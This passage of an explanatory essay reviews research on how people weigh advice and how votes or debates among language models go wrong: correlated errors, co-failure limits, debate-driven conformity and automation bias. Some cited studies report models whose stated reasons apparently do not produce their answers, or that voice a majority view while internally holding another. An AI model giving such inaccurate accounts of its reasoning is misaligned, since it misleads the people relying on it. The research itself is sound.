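The analyst might have a broken-leg fact of her own, for example that all the patients in question take a third drug, which nobody mentioned to the models. Such a fact justifies overriding the rule only if it is well established, the rule lacks it, and its effect is obvious. But people tend to treat too many details as broken-leg facts, including ones that have little bearing on the outcome. Whether to allow overrides therefore depends on how often they improve on the rule.

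Bail decisions offer some of the best evidence. In one US city, an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and recommended release or detention, but judges could overrule it. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overruled it for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained. These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, therefore estimates the misconduct rate if each judge had released the same share of defendants but followed the algorithm's ranking. Actual misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than this estimate on average. When they overrode the algorithm,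 90% of judges did worse than it, and most made override decisions no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The successful judges seem to have had good reasons for overriding the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on facts that it ignored, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The other judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next, by up to about 12 percentage points. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, adds that the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. It also cautions that the comparison covered only 62 judges. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups,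 so an organisation couldn't have identified the good judges by seniority.

Overrides also do badly elsewhere in criminal justice. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff scored each person's risk of reoffending with a standard form, then changed the resulting risk level in 15.4% of cases. Of those changes, 94.1% raised the level. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Cohen et al., in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found no improvement from overrides in the US federal system. These results may be a little unfair to the staff, because a correct override will look like a mistake if the higher risk level leads to closer supervision that prevents a crime.

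A formula can also do worse than people. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of a risk score for judges, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial and found that the score alone would have done worse than the judges.

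People who adjust sales forecasts do better than most bail judges. Across more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, manual adjustments to the computer's figure improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. This roughly fits the broken-leg argument, since a planner who knows about next week's promotion has reason to make a large change, while a small change may reflect little new information. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners adjust forecasts because of information from sales and marketing, but also because the last forecast was badly wrong or because they are optimistic. An analyst who overrules the panel should therefore be able to name a fact the panel lacked.

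### How people weigh advice

Because people in a judge-advisor experiment answer both before and after they see advice, researchers can measure how far the advice moves them. For numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

*weight* = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an analyst first estimates 100, her adviser says 140 and she settles on 112, she has moved 12 of the 40 units, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.75 when her error variance is three times the adviser's. In practice, people often give advice a weight near 0.3 even when the adviser is as accurate as they are, so they miss some of the accuracy they could have gained.

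Answering first seems to be part of the cause. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* describes an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates. They had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. The paper tested two popular explanations, that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's and that they think too highly of themselves, and found neither adequate. So an analyst who answers first may be more likely to stick with her own mistake.

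It is less clear whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who made more, a reluctance known as algorithm aversion. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both results can hold, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm fail and most of Logg and colleagues' had not. An analyst who finds that the fourth model cited a nonexistent paper may then discount that model too heavily, even on questions where it is the best of the four.

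People can use too little of an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants who saw an algorithm's predictions of reoffending changed their own in only 7% of cases. In another study, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but much worse than the algorithm.

### When the advisers write prose

The arithmetic of averaging is the same for language models as for people. The evidence on experts and formulas applies best to an operator who weighs the panel's answers by how convincing they are, since much of what she has beyond a vote count is tone and style. It applies less well to an operator who looks up the cited paper.

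The weights people gave to advice in the classic experiments are harder to apply to language models. Advisers in those experiments typically gave only a number, whereas a language model gives reasons and answers objections. The experiment on combining and revising counts against the idea that people underweighted advice simply because they couldn't see the reasons for it, so an operator may still discount good advice when it comes with good reasons. She may also give a bad answer too much weight because it is well written.

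People's stated trust in an adviser is a poor guide to how far they follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They rated the language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet final donations did not differ across the three conditions. People might respond differently to advice about a factual claim, though, because it can be true or false and a donation can't.

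Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested fixed rules directly on language models. Fifteen models gave probabilities for events from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on what will happen. Models may have seen the outcomes of older questions in training, so the main comparison used 94 questions that were settled only after every model's training had ended. Douven scored the rules with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

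| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on 160 earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Weighted combination trained on the same questions | 0.241 |

The two trained rules beat every individual model. The weighted combination did so partly by giving nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the final answer. An operator reading fifteen explanations is unlikely to do that. The best score is still barely better than answering 50% every time, and the plain average is clearly worse. The questions were hard because the models could not search the web for news.

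The test also shows how hard it is to choose the best model. On the original 208 questions, many of which some models could have memorized, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of fifteen. On the 94 newer ones, it ranked ninth, while the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. In the PAR model's terms, the gap in ability was smaller than it first appeared, and an operator who relied on the original ranking would often have picked the wrong source.

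No person combined the answers in Douven's test, so it cannot show whether an operator would have beaten these rules. It does show that fixed rules vary widely in quality. The best one needed 160 earlier questions with known outcomes. A hospital that asks about drug interactions every day could build up such a record, but an analyst who asks about drugs one day and tax law the next could not. She would have to use the vote or the plain average, and the plain average was right only 51% of the time on Douven's newer questions.

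## How much agreement among models is worth

The analyst's panel split three to one, so the answer by majority vote would be "no". Whether she should believe that majority depends on premise 1 of the argument for trusting her, that disagreement between models exposes errors and agreement is a sign of truth. The mathematical case for this premise dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries.

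### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is about voters who choose between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is right more than half the time, and they err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Voters err independently if one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely.

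If three models are each right on 80% of questions and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% (0.8³) and exactly two on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they always err together, the majority is right on 80%, and adding more such models doesn't raise that figure.

Independence matters even more for unanimous answers. Three independent models would all be right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so their unanimous answers would be right 98.5% of the time. Three models that always err together always agree, and they are right 80% of the time. An operator can't tell from three matching answers whether the models err independently or together.

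The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each model is wrong more often than right. If three independent models are each right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question invites a common misconception, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

Real panels fall between these extremes. The effective number of votes is how many independent models would carry as much information as the panel. To derive it, record each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of that record *v*. For *n* independent models, the share that are wrong has variance *v*/*n*. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance is

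(*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Each model counts as a full vote when φ is 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote when φ is 1. For any φ above 0, *n* cannot exceed 1/φ, however many models the operator adds. The formula assumes that the models are about equally accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise this above about 2.6.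 A panel of four such models, the same size as the analyst's, would be worth about 1.8.

The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The 9.1% error rate on unanimous answers was lower than the best single model's 28.2% on all pairs, so agreement helped identify the questions the models could answer. But if the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

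The vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, only slightly better than the best model's 71.8%. A simulated panel whose members made errors independently was right on about 94%. In two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the models by their past accuracy barely helped.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison is biased toward the humans because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people share does not count as a mistake. Kohli also assumes that annotators are interchangeable. People's errors may well be less alike than models' errors, but the difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

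### Choosing models that differ

In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.39 on average) than between models from the same company (about 0.44). The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Even a larger drop in correlation may do little good. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

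*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, and 8.2% when ρ is 0.26. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%. In this example, making the models more accurate helps more than making their errors less correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

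Selecting models by how they behave seems to work a little better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares panels chosen for diversity with equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten sets of questions, by at most 4.3 per 100. The largest reduction came on a very hard exam, where they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 because they reached a majority less often. An operator might accept that trade, since she at least knows to look further when there is no majority.

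### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlation describes pairs of models, so it can fail to show how the panel behaves as a whole. For example, two imaginary panels, each with models A, B and C, answer ten yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | All right | All right |
| 7 | A and B wrong | Only A wrong |
| 8 | A and C wrong | Only B wrong |
| 9 | B and C wrong | Only C wrong |
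| 10 | All right | All wrong |

In both panels, each model is right on eight questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one. The correlations are therefore identical, and both panels are worth 1.7 votes. Yet a majority vote gets seven questions right in panel X and nine in panel Y. An operator who could always recognise a right answer would get all ten in panel X but only nine in panel Y, because no model there answers question 10 correctly.

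The co-failure rate is the share of questions on which every model is wrong, which is 0% in panel X and 10% in panel Y. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than one minus this rate. This limit applies to a vote, to software that sends each question to the most suitable model, and to an operator who chooses the answer she finds best. The operator can exceed it only by using information from outside their answers, such as a study she found herself. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine the co-failure rate of three or more models, as the two panels illustrate, so measuring it requires a set of questions with known answers.

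Chen measured it in a pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only some of them completed the programming and science tests.

| Task | Questions | Every model wrong | Best model right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500), 67 models | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
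| Graduate science (GPQA), multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Graduate science (GPQA), without answer options | 79 | 12.7% | 77% | 87.3% |

All 67 models failed together on 4.4% of a harder set of mathematics problems. These rates are based on few questions (17 in the first row, 5 in the second and 10 in the last), so the true values could be quite different. Still, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual rate.

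When Chen removed the answer options from the science questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from zero to ten. With 52 models choosing among four options, at least one will often guess correctly, so a co-failure rate of zero doesn't show that any model knew the answer. Operators mostly ask questions without options, so the higher rates are more relevant to them.

Chen's fixed rules couldn't make use of the gap between the best model and the ceiling. Across 455 groups of three models, a majority vote scored lower than the group's best member, by an average of 2 points on a mixture of easier questions and 10 points on harder ones. Software trained to pick the right model for each question scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model.

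### Voting when there is no check

A Colombian law test shows the same gap. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote fell short of that because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

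Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so an operator who would otherwise have picked one at random would gain almost ten points by using the majority vote. Only four of the models scored higher than the vote, and the operator may not know in advance which four.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more votes help when no automatic check is available. They asked five models that anyone can download 335 yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert topics and future events, and collected 25 answers per model to each question. None of five methods for combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. On the questions about future events, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

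One of the five rules suits cases like the analyst's, where a lone dissenter may know something the others don't. The "surprisingly popular" rule asks each voter for an answer and a prediction of how the others will vote, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect this mistake, so Harrisburg gets more votes than the crowd predicts. Among the models, the rule brought no reliable gain, and on the expert questions the opposite of its choice was right 80% of the time. There were only 35 of those questions, but the results give the analyst no reason to think a vote-based rule would tell her when to side with the fourth model.

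Models agree partly for reasons other than having learned the same facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed them strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35. The study is fairly small and left out the leading commercial models, so a stronger panel might do better on the real questions. A later version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests using polling more modestly, to flag questions that need evidence, tools or a person.

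Models can also share a misreading. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for pupils in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 for agreement with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 for agreement with the diagnoses that human raters had settled on.

When models reach the same answer for different reasons, those reasons may not be independent lines of evidence, though an operator may find the agreement more impressive because of them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time, but only about 9% of the clinical concepts that either model cited appeared in both answers. The paper interprets this as rationalisation, meaning that the stated reasons did not produce the answer. If the analyst's three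 models give three different reasons for "no", she should check the reasons before counting them as three pieces of evidence.

AI models often disagree outside tests with known answers. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* had five leading models, all with web search, rate 997 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking site on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". The models were not unanimous on 63% of the claims, and on 75% of those about health. Most of these differences were small. The two furthest-apart verdicts differed by one step (such as "True" and "Mostly True") on 40% of all claims, and by two or more steps on 23%.

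When two models give different verdicts, at most one can be exactly right, so disagreement exposes errors, as premise 1 predicts, but it doesn't show which model made them. Lenz had no correct verdicts to compare the models' verdicts with, so the study also can't show how often the unanimous verdicts were right.

### Why agreement means more in mathematics

Agreement is much better evidence in mathematics. Liu (2026), in a paper also called *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American competition. The model's most frequent answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem separately, was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible when choosing among those solutions. The gain of 20 points is only six problems, but the panel also beat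 the most-frequent-answer rule on 674 olympiad problems, by 72.6% to 65.4%.

Liu also measured how often a vote of the four models was right when they were unanimous.

| Questions | Vote right overall | Vote right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 36.9% | 76.9% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | 70.2% |

How much agreement is worth depends largely on how many wrong answers are possible. A mathematics problem may have one right number and thousands of wrong ones, so if models make different mistakes, two of them are unlikely to give the same number unless it is right. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so models that are wrong are more likely to agree. A yes-or-no question has only one, so any two models that are wrong must agree. The analyst's question about the drugs is a yes-or-no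 question, the kind on which agreement is worth least.

Liu puts this into a formula. If *s* is the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer, the share of questions on which *M* models agree on that answer is

*P*(all *M* models are wrong) × *s*^*M*

Suppose four models are all wrong on 10% of questions. If *s* is 0.3, they agree on the popular wrong answer on fewer than 0.1% of questions. If *s* is 0.9, they agree on it on 6.6%. If the questions are yes-or-no, *s* is 1 and they agree on the wrong answer on 10%. In Liu's tests, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of the broad knowledge questions. Some of the shared science errors came from habits such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

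This also explains why open questions look bad in Chen's results and good in Liu's. Without answer options, it is more likely that every model is wrong, but less likely that they all give the same wrong answer. An operator is then less likely to find a right answer among the panel's answers, but has more reason to believe an answer the models agree on.

The absolute figures from the two studies are hard to reconcile. Liu's four models scored 95.6% on all of MATH-500, which is above the ceiling Chen found for 67 models on part of it. Chen's marking may have been stricter, in which case some of the shared failures were not real errors. But Liu's panel scored only 36.9% on GPQA, where Chen's best model scored 84.6%, so something in Liu's set-up probably held the models back. The contrast between mathematics and multiple choice is more believable than the exact percentages.

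Wrong answers in mathematics don't always scatter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a question from a well-known mathematics collection wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Agreement is still informative for some tasks outside mathematics. *FORUM* (2026) combines models that locate objects in pictures from a description. An answer was right 31% of the time when one model gave it, 60% when two did and 85% when three did.

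Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a varied panel. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that a vote over many runs picks the answer the model gives most often. If a model is right in 40% of runs and gives three different wrong answers in 20% each, a large vote will be right. If the other 60% of runs all give the same wrong answer, the vote will be wrong, and more runs will only make that answer look more certain. The researchers tested 13 small models on school mathematics, instructing them to answer before explaining. A single run was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 runs was right 54.4% of the time, but voting was barely more accurate than a single run.

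### Averaging models' estimates

Averaging cancels random error but not bias, so its value for numerical estimates depends on how much of the models' error is random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Averaging 30 runs of the same model cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the runs had been unbiased on each question. Most of the error was common to all of a model's runs on a question. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

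Mixing five models of similar accuracy produced 6.6% less error than averaging runs of each model separately. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than averaging runs of the most accurate model alone. An earlier paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič had found one team of five small models that outperformed all its members, so such gains are possible but apparently hard to achieve. They also cite Chuang and colleagues (2025), who took the median of 30 runs and found large gains for weak models but none for the strongest. Averaging is therefore most useful to an operator who has only weak models, or several similar ones and no record of which is best.

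### When models read each other's answers

So far the models have voted without seeing one another's answers. In a debate, they read those answers and may change their own before the vote. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates between three copies of the same small model, and did this with three different models. In a control condition, each copy had the same number of chances to revise but saw only its own earlier answer.

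After three rounds of debate, the majority vote was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest of these gains could have been due to chance. Debate also made agreement less trustworthy, because the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than in the control condition.

Longer debates nearly eliminated disagreement. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, 94% to 99% of the groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% in the control condition. The three debaters then counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had revised alone. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it chose the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. If the analyst's models had debated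 before she saw their answers, the fourth might well have switched to the other three's answer, and she might never have heard of the paper.

The explanation a model gives for changing its answer may not be the reason it changed. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading the others' answers, without writing any reasoning. When a model changed its answer in the debate, it had already switched to the new answer at this point in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models which give in to a majority still represent their original premise internally. It notes that if models only repeat what the majority says, a debate's stated consensus exaggerates how much they agree.

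However, models sometimes change their answers without being influenced by the others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o questions that the copies had disagreed on. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer without seeing the others'. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the copy adopted another copy's answer after seeing it, sometimes correcting a mistake and sometimes making one. Reading each other's full reasoning made the copies more accurate individually, but it improved the majority vote no more than having each copy reconsider alone.

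Answering a second time can itself improve accuracy. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's school mathematics test, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points when a model saw one other model's answers and by 26.6 points when it saw answers from 29 others. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated whether answers were correct, and no group did better than its strongest member working alone.

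These experiments mostly used small or older models, and stronger ones may argue more productively. But even if debate improves the answer, four models that have read each other's work may agree only because three adopted the fourth's answer. If the operator wants to treat agreement as evidence, she should count the answers the models gave before the exchange, which she can see only if the council saves them.

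## How often people accept a wrong answer from one AI

When every model on a panel makes the same mistake, only the operator can catch it. The argument for trusting her assumes that she can tell right answers from wrong ones (premise 2) and that she will do so in routine work (premise 3). The simplest way to test both premises is to give one person one AI, make sure some of its answers are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the person accepts.

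### Automation bias

This research began in aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle.

Following wrong advice, as these pilots did, is an error of commission. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When it failed near the end, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device. The analyst writing the memo on two drugs would make an error of commission if she repeated a model's false summary of a paper, and an error of omission if she forgot to ask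 about kidney disease because the model didn't mention it.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is when people stop monitoring a machine because it has been reliable. A complacent analyst stops opening citations because the last fifty were fine, while an analyst with automation bias may read everything and still believe the model over the paper in front of her. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both involve attention. They also concluded that experts are prone to both and that training doesn't easily remove either.

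A person can accept a wrong answer without being biased. If a model is right about 95% of dosages and an analyst working alone is right about 70%, it is sensible for her to delegate to the model, even though she will accept about five wrong answers in every hundred. This differs from automation bias because she would rely on the model less if it became less accurate, and would reject its answer if she had good evidence against it.

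### Measuring reliance in both directions

Two measures together cover wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

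Suppose the analyst answers ten yes-or-no questions, sees one model's answers and may then change her own.

| Her first answer | Model's answer | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | Keeps her answer | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Switches in 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | Holds firm in 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 1 out of 2, or 50%. She ends with seven right answers, two more than she had alone but no more than the model had. If she had switched at random whenever she and the model disagreed, the two percentages would add up to about 100%. Hers add up to 125%, so she has some ability to tell when the model is right.

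In medicine, researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a clinician gives up a correct judgement because of wrong advice from a computer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI made them more accurate overall, but about 7% of consultations were negative. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

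Such low rates can be misleading because they depend on how often the machine is wrong and the clinician is right. In the ten-case example, the analyst gives up a right answer once. That is 10% of all her cases, but 50% of the two in which she is right and the model is wrong.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

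In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from it.

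Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates how often this happens, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people would have given anyway. Someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the trap and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

Comparing participants with the group that had no chatbot gives a better estimate. Assuming that wrong advice never helped anyone and right advice never hurt anyone, participants switched to the chatbot's answer in about 46% of cases where switching would correct a mistake and about 31% of cases where it would introduce one. So they had a limited ability to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

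In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered everyone's accuracy. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved 12.1% of the puzzles on which it was wrong with the limit, and 20.4% without it.

The third experiment offered half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had worked out more of the right ones themselves, rather than because they judged the chatbot better. They were much better than the control group at solving a puzzle without it (64.2% against 42.4%). By the same rough calculation as before, they switched in 47% of cases where switching helped and 29% where it hurt,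 almost the same as the control group's 45% and 28%. This comparison is only approximate because the unaided scores come from a single puzzle per person.

People who reject a chatbot's wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7.1%.

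### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments did not record whether people would have preferred not to answer. This matters for an operator, because "I could not establish this" is often the right thing to write in a memo. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also ask a model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong about such details.

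In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a replication that used wrong answers prepared in advance, the shares were 44% and 3%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the study's headline figures, in which accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

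Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid off only if they were more than 50% sure. Yet those who could ask the model declined only 2% of the questions and were right 17% of the time. In the next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes before every question. People with the model then declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it.

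In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen whether or not anyone asked for it, and people who saw it declined only 1% of the questions when no money was at stake. So an operator who never chose to consult an AI may be just as affected, for example by a summary at the top of search results.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model that was nearly always wrong, because people who follow a good model may be delegating sensibly, whereas nobody gains by delegating to a bad one. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person can know at the time. Chatbots answer many everyday questions correctly, and participants had little reason to suspect that this one was bad at film details. Their mistake may have been to assume that it was as good at this as at other things. That would still be a serious problem for an operator, who often doesn't know which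 subjects a model is bad at.

### Whether people notice that an AI is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people who start out trusting a bad model learn from experience to trust it less. People answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for one option. For the first four discussions, researchers assigned each person an assistant that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never.

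When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they quickly learned whether to trust the assistant. They trusted it 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, people apparently did not notice within four discussions that an assistant was always wrong. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the assistant that was always right.

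The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People who know more about the subject might do better. Jones and colleagues found that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only if the person was already confident in an answer.

Even when people can see how often an AI fails, they may adjust too little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. At the success rates they had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, but the average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Between the best and worst versions, the expected value fell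 by 20 cents and the average bid by only 6. The low bids for the best version suggest under-reliance, though participants may have doubted that they could write the instructions the tool needed.

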